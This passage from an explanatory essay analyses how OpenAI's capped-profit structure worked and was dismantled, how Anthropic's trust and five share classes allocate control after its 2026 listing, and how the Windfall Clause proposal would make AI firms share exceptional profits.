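The clause has since lost its force in two steps. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and that Microsoft would keep its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032 whether or not AGI was declared. A declaration could still make that licence non-exclusive and end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which would otherwise last until 2030. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that the licence would no longer be exclusive and that its revenue-share payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of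 OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total. Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in effect, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported its removal.

The Information reported that those payments are limited to $38bn, according to GeekWire's coverage of Nadella's testimony. Microsoft therefore still has one capped claim on OpenAI, although the returns on its shares are no longer capped.

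### What the cap was for

OpenAI gave two reasons for capping returns. It wanted most of the value it created to benefit everyone, and it wanted investors and employees to balance commercial success with safety. The caps could serve the first aim only if OpenAI's profits exceeded them.

The second aim depends on how people respond to the prospect of money. As Weiss reconstructs the reasoning, many shareholders would give up some profit to protect the public, but might not if the profit were large enough. A cap keeps the possible profit below that point. Even a shareholder who cares only about money may choose differently under a cap, as the launch decision described earlier shows.

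In that example, the investor expected $100m from launching at once and $88m from delaying for safety tests. A cap of ten times its $20m cuts its payout from a $5bn sale from $1bn to $200m:

- launch now: 10% × $200m = $20m;
- delay for tests: 8% × $200m + 40% × $20m = $16m + $8m = $24m.

The investor now prefers the tests because the cap cuts its payout from the $5bn sale by four-fifths and does not change its payout from the $100m sale. A better chance of a modest success is therefore worth more to the investor than a slightly better chance of a huge one.

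| Cap on the investor's return | Launch now | Delay for tests | Investor prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, or 50x and above | $100m | $88m | Launch |
| 20x ($400m) | $40m | $40m | Neither |
| 10x ($200m) | $20m | $24m | Delay |
| 3x ($60m) | $6m | $12.8m | Delay |

The preference changes at a cap of 20x. OpenAI's first-round cap of 100x would have had no effect here, since even the $5bn sale pays the investor only 50 times its money.

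Under the cap, part of the financial reward for launching early goes to whoever owns the returns above the cap. If the owner is a nonprofit, as at OpenAI, it expects $80m from launching early and $64m from delaying. Delaying for the tests leaves the investor $4m better off, but it leaves the nonprofit $16m worse off and the founders and employees, if uncapped, still $48m worse off, for a combined loss of $60m. OpenAI capped its employees too, which would shift more of the gain from an early launch to the nonprofit. The design therefore relies on the nonprofit's directors putting its mission ahead of its income.

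### When a cap makes an investor less careful

Weiss gives an example in which a cap has the opposite effect. A startup called Alpha is worth $100m and has two equal shareholders, each of whom can veto any safety decision. Its managers propose a safety feature that would benefit the public. The feature is equally likely to raise the company's value to $120m, for instance by preventing lawsuits, or to lower it to $90m because it costs more than it saves. On average, it adds $5m to the company's value.

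An uncapped shareholder gains $2.5m in expectation and supports the feature. The other shareholder's view depends on the cap.

| Cap on the shareholder's payout | Payout without the feature | Average payout with it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | $5m | $5m | None |
| $50m | $50m | $47.5m | −$2.5m |
| $500m | $50m | $52.5m | +$2.5m |

With a $50m cap, the shareholder gains nothing if the feature succeeds and loses $5m if it fails. Unless it cares enough about the public to accept an expected loss of $2.5m, it will veto a feature that is good for the company and everyone else. With a $5m cap, its payoff is the same either way, so even mild concern for others would be enough for it to support the feature.

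With Weiss's numbers, the shareholder loses from the feature only if the cap is between $45m and $55m, a narrow range close to what it would have received anyway. But a company whose value is rising may pass through such a range, and investors about to reach their caps have the most reason to resist anything that puts the payout at risk.

The careful choice affects the spread of outcomes differently in the two examples. A capped investor receives the smaller of its share and the cap, so it ignores gains above the cap but counts every loss below it. Safety tests that make the company less likely to fail benefit this investor. A safety feature that is itself a gamble may add value only above the cap, where the investor can't collect it. A cap therefore encourages safety measures that protect the company's existing value but can discourage those that risk some of that value for a larger gain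 later.

The result also depends on whether the investor has another way to profit. In the launch example, the 10x cap leaves the investor only $4m better off with the tests. If the investor were a cloud provider, it would still want to launch early if it expected that to add more than $4m to its profit from selling computing power. Hood wrote in 2019 that if OpenAI succeeded, Microsoft would earn far more from cloud revenue than from its capped investment. Managers can have outside interests too. Weiss cites press reports that OpenAI did business, or discussed doing so, with companies in which Altman held a stake, including the fusion startup Helion.

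OpenAI faced commercial pressure despite its cap on investors' returns. Mira Murati, then a senior manager, testified about notes from 2022 in which $100m of revenue was the goal people in the company mentioned most. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach that figure before they would justify the next investment, which might be as much as $10bn. A company that has to keep raising money needs to please its investors well before their returns reach a cap.

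The 20% yearly increase in the cap creates a trade-off between safety and public benefit. With a fixed cap, an investor that expects to reach it wants the money soon, because waiting lowers its annual return. A rising cap compensates the investor for waiting, which gives it less reason to hurry a launch. But every increase comes out of the nonprofit's share, leaving less money for public benefit.

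### How the caps ended

Reuters reported that investors in OpenAI's $6.6bn round in 2024 made their money conditional on OpenAI changing its structure and removing the profit cap within two years. Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* adds that investors in the latest two rounds could reportedly reclaim $26.6bn plus interest if OpenAI was still under nonprofit control after certain deadlines.

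On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that would run OpenAI's operations. The nonprofit would give up control in exchange for shares, and would hire staff to do charitable work in areas such as health care and education.

The plan could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, did not block it. In April 2025, more than 30 people signed an open letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), asking them to stop it. According to Fortune, the signatories included nine former OpenAI employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. They argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, which is different from building AGI, and that selling control of the business would not serve that purpose at any price.

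On 5 May, OpenAI dropped the part of the plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati) reports that Delaware's attorney general implied she had played a part in the change. OpenAI still meant to convert investors' profit-sharing units into ordinary stock. Altman said the capped structure had made sense when it looked as though a single AGI effort might dominate.

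The critics had won on control but not on the profit caps. In a follow-up letter from Not for Private Gain (2025), they called the new proposal a possible step in the right direction and asked for details. *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General* reports that they also argued that five of six important safeguards would disappear, including the profit caps and investors' agreement to put the mission first. The article also describes OpenAI's letter to the attorney general, which conceded that nonprofit oversight had deterred some investors.

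OpenAI still needed Microsoft's consent. A Microsoft executive testified that the company's veto over "Major Decisions" covered the conversion to a PBC. OpenAI was under pressure to settle, because a financing led by the Japanese investor SoftBank depended on completing the change by the end of 2025. The two companies also had to agree on what share of the new corporation Microsoft would receive for its capped claim. Morgan Stanley, advising Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122bn to $177bn, while Goldman Sachs, advising OpenAI, valued it at $353bn. In September the companies settled on 32.5% for Microsoft, which fell to about 27% after SoftBank's round.

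OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general indicated that they would not object. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft's shares were worth about $135bn at the new valuation of $500bn. That already exceeded Microsoft's capped claim, which would have been $110bn after one 20% increase.

OpenAI now says all holders own the same type of ordinary stock, and GeekWire reports that the deal removed Microsoft's caps entirely. The critics noted in November that OpenAI had not disclosed in detail what had happened to the caps. But if all shares rise in proportion to the company's value, there is no obvious way to cap any holder's return.

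### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received a 26% stake, worth about $130bn at the time, in the new company, OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the foundation also has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of the company and replace them at any time. Most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board.

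The foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive more shares later at a set price. It gets those shares if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds that level. OpenAI calls the additional equity "significant" but gives no number. A tenfold rise over 15 years requires average growth of 16.6% a year.

Whether the foundation gained or lost financially depends on how much OpenAI turns out to be worth. The comparison below assumes that the 2023 terms were as Schizer described them, that nobody had received any payments yet, and that no investors joined later. Of the $275bn in targets, $269bn belonged to holders other than the nonprofit. Once the company was worth enough to pay everyone, the nonprofit would have received its full value minus $269bn. Under the new terms it receives 26% of the value, ignoring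 the warrant and any dilution. The two are equal at a company value V where:

V − $269bn = 0.26 × V, so V = $269bn / 0.74 = $363bn

Above a threshold of $363bn, the old terms would have paid the nonprofit more. The threshold would rise by 20% a year if the other holders' claims grew at that rate.

| 20% increases before payment | Other holders' claims | Value above which the old terms pay more |
|---|---|---|
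| None | $269bn | $363bn |
| 1 | $323bn | $436bn |
| 4 | $558bn | $754bn |
| 10 | $1.67tn | $2.25tn |
| 15 | $4.14tn | $5.60tn |

At the October 2025 valuation of $500bn, and after one increase, the old terms would have left the nonprofit with $177bn on paper, $47bn more than its new shares were worth. But the claims of investors who joined after January 2023 could have erased that difference. If the $26.6bn from the two latest rounds had come with a cap of only 1.8x, those investors could have taken the whole $47bn.

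The $500bn price also reflected the expectation that the caps would be removed, and investors would presumably have paid less for capped stakes. At Goldman Sachs's estimate of $353bn, the old terms would have left the nonprofit about $30bn, while a 26% stake would have been worth $92bn. At either of Morgan Stanley's figures, the company could not have paid the investors' targets in full, and the nonprofit would have received nothing beyond its own small target.

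The nonprofit therefore exchanged a claim on nearly all the value of a very large success for a share that has value even if OpenAI does only moderately well. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit now had a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives. Under the old terms it might have waited many years, while the other holders' claims grew by 20% a year. For the nonprofit's share of OpenAI's value to keep rising, that value would have had to grow by more than 20% a year, a higher threshold than the warrant's 16.6%.

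OpenAI's value has risen quickly. It reportedly raised money in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25tn. After two increases, the 2023 claims would have come to $387bn, leaving $863bn for the nonprofit and all later investors. A 26% stake would be worth $325bn before dilution, so the nonprofit would have done better under the old terms unless later investors' claims exceeded $538bn. Claims that large are conceivable, since OpenAI raised $122bn in one round in March 2026, but it might have raised less with the caps in place.

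The exchange also weakened the original promise to the public. Under the caps, the nonprofit would have received every dollar of value above a certain level. It now receives about a quarter of each additional dollar, plus whatever the warrant adds, and ordinary shareholders receive the rest.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38m in its early years, sued the company, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. He argued that they had turned a charity into a business for private gain, and that Microsoft had helped them. He sought as much as $134bn. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit, and that Musk had accepted in 2017 the need for a for-profit company.

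Musk testified that the 2019 and 2021 investments had been acceptable because OpenAI limited the returns, according to The Mendocino Voice. Fortune's *Elon Musk gets testy on the stand* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's lawyer pressed the point, Musk answered that it "depends on how high the cap is", and that with a "super high" cap OpenAI was really a for-profit company. Hood had expressed much the same doubt inside Microsoft seven years earlier.

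On 18 May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported. The court therefore never had to decide how high a charity may set such a cap. The claim against Microsoft failed on the same ground. Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI* (2026) noted that a separate question, whether OpenAI and Microsoft had broken antitrust law when raising money, remained open.

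The verdict left the recapitalisation in place without settling whether it was consistent with OpenAI's charitable purpose. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, a commentary from the University of Western Australia, makes this point and describes OpenAI as, in practice, a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder. Four days after the verdict, OpenAI confidentially filed draft papers for a stock-market listing, though Altman has since said it will not list before 2027.

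Outsiders could not have judged the caps properly while they were in force. The memo with Microsoft's $92bn target dates from January 2023 but became public only at the trial, more than six months after OpenAI replaced the caps with ordinary shares.

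## Anthropic's separation of votes from money

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, limited what investors could vote on and, unlike OpenAI, never capped what they could earn. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021. One of them, Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, had written most of OpenAI's charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, the founders held a majority of the ordinary shareholder votes, and a trust with no financial stake could elect most of the board.

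### The first three rounds

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long paid for research on the dangers of AI, led Anthropic's first round of $124m in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, which raised $580m and closed in April 2022. Amodei later said that Bankman-Fried got non-voting shares and no board seat.

This mattered when FTX collapsed later that year. Its bankruptcy estate held roughly 8% of Anthropic and sold shares to institutions in 2024 for a reported $884m, according to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*. The estate had to raise as much as possible for FTX's creditors, so if the shares had carried votes, those votes would have gone to whoever paid the most.

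The venture firm Spark Capital led the third round, of $450m, in May 2023. Anthropic gave investors in that round and later ones the more conventional right to elect a director to a new board seat, which Yasmin Razavi of Spark took.

Corporate investors soon put in much larger sums. TIME reported in 2024 that Anthropic had raised $7bn in a year, mostly from Amazon and Google. Neither received voting shares or a board seat, whereas Microsoft's first $1bn had given it a veto over OpenAI's major decisions.

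### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic announced the Long-Term Benefit Trust in September 2023. Unlike OpenAI's nonprofit, the trust is strictly a mission steward, with no claim on profits.

Anthropic presented the trust as an answer to a weakness in public benefit corporation law, which leaves the election of directors to shareholders. The company created a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust, whose trustees use it to elect and remove some of the directors. Anthropic called this an experiment and said it was not yet ready to recommend the design to others.

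The trust has seats for five trustees, who may not hold a financial stake in Anthropic. Existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The trust serves a stated purpose rather than named beneficiaries, so nobody would have an obvious right to sue if the trustees neglected that purpose. The trust agreement therefore gives enforcement rights to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough equity for long enough.

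The trust's power over the board grew in stages that depended on time and on how much money Anthropic had raised. In late 2023 a spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust elected one of five directors and would eventually elect three (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). Anthropic had promised it a majority within four years, by September 2027. The trust selected Jay Kreps, who runs the data company Confluent, in 2024. In 2025 it chose Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix (*Netflix chairman Reed Hastings joins board of AI giant Anthropic*, Los Angeles Times). On 14 April 2026, Anthropic announced that the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, had given trust-appointed directors a majority.

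Class T stock also came with what Anthropic called protective provisions, but these were weaker than the ones venture investors normally get. The trust received advance notice of actions that could significantly alter the company or its business, but could not veto them. The trustees could use the notice to object, or to replace directors before the action went ahead.

A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also amend the trust or its powers without the trustees' agreement, and the required majority rose as the trust gained seats. Anthropic did not give the percentages when it announced the design, though they determine who can protect the trust as well as who can weaken it. With a threshold of 80%, for example, any group with just over a fifth of the votes could block a change. Founders with a stake that large could defend the trust against all the other shareholders, but investors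 who persuaded the founders to join them might have had the votes to dismantle it.

### Five classes of shares

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026, after several confidential drafts. A deal lawyer compared the drafts in The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) and found that the first had no special share for the founders. Anthropic added that share in a later draft, so the founders' voting majority dates from the preparations for the listing, not the 2023 design.

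Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* sets out the five classes of common stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on the company's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the total on general matters | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes the directors who form the board's majority | None |
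| N | Mainly strategic partners | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | None |

The Class F share carries 501 votes for every 499 that Class A holders have, so its vote count rises whenever Anthropic issues more Class A stock. Because these votes do not depend on the founders' economic stake, Anthropic's founders could sell nearly all their stock without losing their voting majority, unlike founders who rely on ten-vote shares.

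Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of the seven can normally direct it, as Protos notes in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If there is no majority, the share generally follows the votes of the Class A holders. For example, if one founder has left and the other six split evenly on a proposal that 60% of Class A votes oppose, 60% of the Class F share's votes also go against it, and it fails. Libnanews' *Anthropic* reports that some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, which makes this fallback more likely.

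The founders also vote their own Class A stock. A second Financial Express article titled *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding after the listing at 1.6% of the total vote. The seven holdings add about 11 percentage points to the 50.1%, so the founders control roughly 61% of general votes when they all agree. They own about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026).

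Amazon and Google each hold Class N shares that were worth more than $100bn at the offering price, but neither can vote them on general matters. Class N stock generally converts to Class A and gains a vote when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. Those new votes dilute the other Class A holders but not Founder LLC, because the Class F share gains enough votes to keep its 50.1%.

### Electing the board, seat by seat

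Anthropic's board has seven directors. The trust elects four, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and shareholders elect the other three.

The listing gave the founders a guaranteed majority of the shareholder vote, so Founder LLC decides the three shareholder seats. Its candidate wins by 50.1% to 49.9% even if every Class A shareholder votes for someone else. The venture investors from the 2023 and later rounds used to elect a director of their own. They lost that guaranteed seat with the listing, because under the rules Libnanews describes, shareholders as a whole elect every director whom the trust does not.

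The trust uses the single Class T share to fill its board seats, which are not part of the general shareholder vote. Three trust seats and three founder-controlled seats would be a tie, so the trust's fourth seat determines which side has the majority.

Accounts of that seat differ. The Tech Portal and a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Who controls powerful AI?*, say without qualification that the trust elects a majority of the board. Libnanews, working from the final prospectus, writes only that the trust "generally" elects and removes those directors. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reviewed the filing in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and called one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the rest. Before the listing, Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, asked whether the trust really elected a majority and answered "Kinda". These accounts don't establish whether anyone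 besides the trustees has a say in filling the seat.

If the trustees alone choose the fourth director, their four directors can outvote the other three on any matter by voting together. If the founders or someone else must approve the choice, each side has three reliable votes, and the seventh director decides the vote when the two sides disagree. The trust could then block the founders' preferred candidate but could not install its own. If the seat stayed empty during a disagreement, the board could tie 3–3. A tied motion fails, so a tie on stopping a product launch would let management go ahead unless the launch itself needed the board's approval.

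Even a secure majority gives the trustees only indirect power over management. The spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust "could not remove the CEO or President", and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* finds no such power in the prospectus either. The trustees would have to elect directors willing to dismiss the chief executive, or replace directors who refused. This process might work in a long dispute about how Anthropic is run, but it is a slow way to stop a single release.

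### If the founders leave or the trust's share lapses

The Class F share has no expiry date. If the number of eligible founders stays below three for 90 consecutive days, a further 450-day period begins, after which Anthropic takes back the share without payment. At least five of the seven founders must have become ineligible for this to happen. The founders' majority can therefore last about 18 months after the group becomes too small. It can also end for other reasons, such as the dissolution of Founder LLC.

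After that, the employees' Class E shares expire, and Class A holders elect the directors the trust doesn't choose. Directors serve three-year terms in three groups of similar size. If the three shareholder-elected seats were spread evenly among the groups, someone who bought most of the Class A stock would need three annual elections to fill them all. The trust would still choose the other directors, which is why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

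Anthropic has also planned for the loss of the trust's share. Reuters reports that even if the Class T stock passed to someone not committed to the mission, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. However, independent trustees would no longer elect directors. If the Class T share ended while the founders' share survived, and the trust's seats went to a general vote, Founder LLC would choose the entire board.

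### The listing and the warnings to investors

Anthropic priced its public offering at $83 a share on 18 November 2026, above its target range of $70 to $78. The stock began trading on Nasdaq the next day and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The offering raised $81.3bn from about 980 million shares. Roughly 956 million were new, and the founders sold the rest, receiving about $280m each. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies bought a further $26bn of stock privately. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth $1.1 trillion based on the shares already outstanding, or about $1.5 trillion including stock due to employees and others.

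Anthropic gave buyers ample warning about their lack of control. It told them that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests in the short, medium or long term, and that these decisions "may negatively impact the value of our Class A common stock", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. It might delay or abandon opportunities to serve its public benefit purpose. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports from the prospectus that the interests of the trust, Founder LLC and the individual founders might differ from those of other shareholders. Jarvis (2026), in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, counted more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, including a warning that voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

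These warnings are weak evidence that Anthropic will give up profit for safety. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from shareholders who might later claim they were misled. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had played down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to look more like a normal company. Still, the warnings make it harder for a shareholder to complain if the board delays a product and the share price falls.

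The offering price also shows that public investors will buy shares with very little voting power, at least in a company whose revenue is growing as fast as Anthropic's. It doesn't show how much more they would have paid for shares with a real vote.

### Anthropic's case for the design

Anthropic argues that its mission is safer with the founders and the trustees than with whoever owns the shares. Its filing describes the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The structure makes it difficult to carry out a hostile takeover or for shareholders to remove directors over a costly decision. Reuters links the structure to Anthropic's long-standing concern that powerful AI could fall into the hands of authoritarian or malicious people.

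Anthropic also claims an advantage in stability. In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him five days later under pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and the company's staff, many of whom held valuable equity. Anthropic's investors and customers immediately asked whether the same could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it could not. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders, whereas Anthropic's have to consider shareholders' financial interests. The people who elect most of Anthropic's directors also do not sit on the board.

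Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, agreed that stability was a central aim. But when asked, Hadfield told TheWrap that she thought a crisis like OpenAI's could happen at Anthropic. Directors chosen by the trust could still dismiss a chief executive the staff and investors wanted to keep.

By leaving returns uncapped, Anthropic also avoided the conflict OpenAI had with its investors over removing the caps. By June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1bn. It says in the filing that the capability and safety of frontier AI are "mutually reinforcing" in its culture, which implies that money spent on stronger models also helps it make them safe. If so, a structure that attracts capital serves the mission directly, but the same capital makes the trustees' job harder if more capable models mostly bring the dangers sooner.

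### What the trustees can find out

The trustees are outsiders who do not run the company or set its strategy. They need test results to judge whether a model is safe, and Anthropic's staff produce or commission most of those results. The trustees have a right to notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, but a routine model release might not be one. Anthropic also takes part in choosing new trustees, so a critic might expect the trust to favour people who get on with management.

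Critics also doubt the trustees' expertise. The trustees in 2023 included Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center and a well-known researcher on keeping AI systems under human control. Recent appointees have come mostly from public life and other sciences, including Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

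The best reply is that the trustees can elect directors to assess models for them. Delaware law entitles directors to inspect a company's records for purposes related to their role. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Neither is an AI researcher, but Narasimhan runs a drug company, which may not sell a new drug until regulators have reviewed its safety trials. Anthropic says the trustees themselves should have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. One of them, Cuéllar, co-led California's working group on frontier AI models.

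This answer works only if the directors ask for information that management has not offered, and pass on enough of it for the trustees to judge the directors' performance. If the company had to give the trustees every safety report directly, before each major release, the trustees would depend less on the directors and management.

### The founders' counterweights

The trust picks most of the directors, but the founders have several ways to resist it. They run the company day to day and control the three other board seats. Mowshowitz also reads the filing as letting the founders and employees overrule the trust if they act together. Employees vote through their Class E shares, and each employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

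Anthropic can reply that the founders cannot overrule the trust on their own. Tying employees' votes to their charitable pledges also gives the most influence to people who have given up some of their gains. This is an unusual attempt to keep money from deciding the vote, although employees who have pledged shares may still want them to rise in value so that their charities receive more.

It is less clear that the employees would restrain the founders in a serious dispute. At OpenAI, most of the staff sided with the chief executive against the board. If Anthropic's trustees replaced several directors to stop a release that the founders wanted, the employees might well side with the founders too. The trust's attempt to use its full power would then fail. The trust has a better chance of prevailing when the founders or the staff disagree among themselves.

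*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, published in the newsletter itbb in July 2026, examined who could make Anthropic postpone its next training run. It concluded that the company's own safety policy, its customers, its computing suppliers and its future public shareholders had either already failed or never had the means, and that the trust's power would depend on the prospectus. Under the published terms, the trustees could try to bring about a postponement by electing directors who would vote for it. But they would have to win over several people, and the founders and staff may be able to undo the result.

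The founders' counterweights may also protect safety. Trustees can make mistakes, and future ones might care more about economic growth or national advantage than about caution. If the founders are more careful, their power is a second safeguard, but the design offers little protection if both groups are wrong.

### Uncapped shares and the pressure for speed

Moving votes away from shareholders does not change what they gain from a fast launch. Under Anthropic's design, the uncapped investor in the earlier launch example would still prefer to launch immediately, but it could not vote out a board that chose to run the tests.

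The founders, however, have both votes and money. Each held almost 240 million shares after the offering, so a 10% rise in the $83 price adds about $2bn to each founder's stake, before subtracting what they have promised to give away. Some directors also have a financial interest, since the rule against holding a stake applies to trustees but not to the directors they elect. Hastings holds 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price, and a charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300m more. Liddell, who sits on the safety committee, proposed to buy $3m worth. These sums may not influence people who are already rich, but they restore part of the financial incentive that the board was supposed to be insulated from.

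Anthropic's commitments to suppliers create another kind of pressure. The company has committed to about $895bn of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8bn due within 12 months. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96bn, or $67.8bn a year at that rate. Anthropic must pay for much of the capacity whether or not it uses it, so a long pause would reduce its income and leave it with the bills. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to speed up AI development, and that the company tells investors it would lose to its rivals if it failed at this.

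Amodei answered the criticism on the day of the listing. He said Anthropic would pace its training and releases, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", and would not give in to business or political pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He had earlier given the critic Nathan Calvin a list of decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying a model. Mowshowitz reproduces the list in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* and accepts that the costs were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced several of the decisions.

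Amodei also argued that the offering made it easier to resist pressure, and the accounts support this for the near term. Anthropic had $131.8bn in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the offering and private sale brought in about $105bn more. Together these would cover the next year's commitments more than three times over, even if the company earned nothing, but only about a quarter of the full $895bn. Anthropic could therefore withstand a delay of months much more easily than one of several years.

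## Commitments to share exceptional profits with the public

Anthropic set no limit on what its investors can earn, but it has promised 5% of its shares to a fund for the public's benefit. Promises like this affect who gains if an AI company becomes enormously profitable, but they don't change its board, vetoes or safety tests. They could therefore spread the money widely without making any product safer.

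### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) contains the most detailed proposal. The researchers, from Oxford University, suggested that AI companies sign a binding windfall commitment, a promise to give away part of any future profits above a very high threshold. They feared that advanced AI might put many people out of work while the shareholders of a few companies collected most of the gains.

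The payment depends on a company's yearly pre-tax profit as a share of world output, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. As with income tax, each rate applies only to the profit inside its bracket. In the report's example, a company earns $5tn in 2060, when world output is $268tn.

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Profit in this bracket | Company owes |
|---|---|---|---|
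| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268bn | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2.412tn | $24bn |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2.32tn | $464bn |
| Above 10% | 50% | None | Nothing |

The company owes $488bn, just under a tenth of its profit. O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as examples. The 1% rate roughly matches what large American companies already give to charity. Its main purpose is to get the company used to paying, and to give a court evidence that the company meant to be bound, before the sums become enormous.

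If world output is now roughly $120tn, the 1% rate starts at a yearly profit of $120bn and the 20% rate at $1.2tn. Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, made about $132bn after tax in 2025, so it would already owe a small sum at the 1% rate. Anthropic's yearly revenue is well below the first threshold. Under these brackets, a company could therefore make its shareholders extremely rich and owe the public little or nothing.

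### When directors may sign it

Delaware companies may give to charity, but their directors must act in the company's interest, and courts expect gifts to be reasonable in size. Judges take some guidance from the tax code, which lets a company deduct gifts of up to 10% of its taxable income. One court approved a settlement that included a museum donation worth between 7% and 17% of the company's net income, depending on whose valuation was used. A promise to give away half of some future profits looks hard to defend by that standard.

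O'Keefe and colleagues answer that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors sign. They compare it with the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors valued the company at $100m. Those options eventually produced a gain of more than $5.3bn, but they were probably reasonable pay when Facebook granted them.

Suppose that in 2019 a company had a 1% chance of reaching the $5tn profit in 2060 and then owing $488bn every year for ever. O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at $649m, multiplying each payment by 0.9 for every year of waiting. The more common method, dividing by 1.1 for each year, gives about $1.1bn. The largest corporate cash donor of 2015, Gilead Sciences, gave $414m in the same 2010 dollars. The commitment would have been expensive but not absurd, and directors could have justified it by citing easier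 recruitment, public goodwill and a lower risk of hostile taxes.

This defence weakens as a company succeeds. If the same payments had a 10% chance of starting in ten years, their expected cost would be about $207bn. Directors of an ordinary corporation could hardly call that a reasonable gift, which is why the report warned in 2020 that time to make such commitments was running out. A frontier AI company that wanted to sign today would do better to rely on public benefit corporation status, which lets directors weigh the public's interest openly, or to ask its shareholders to approve the commitment.

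### Who would collect the money

Somebody must have the right to sue if the company doesn't pay. Under the Windfall Clause, that right belongs to the "distributor", the body that receives the money and passes it on. If a company signs before a distributor exists, there may be nobody who can enforce its promise.

The report addresses several ways a company might avoid payment. The contract can cover the parent company and all its subsidiaries, so that moving profits between them doesn't reduce what they owe. Paying the money out as dividends first would be illegal, because the debt to the distributor reduces the surplus from which a company may pay dividends. Selling the technology to a company that hasn't signed the contract would achieve little, since the sale price counts as profit. But hiring deals like those of 2024 could still get around the clause, because only the licence fee reaches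 the company that made the promise.

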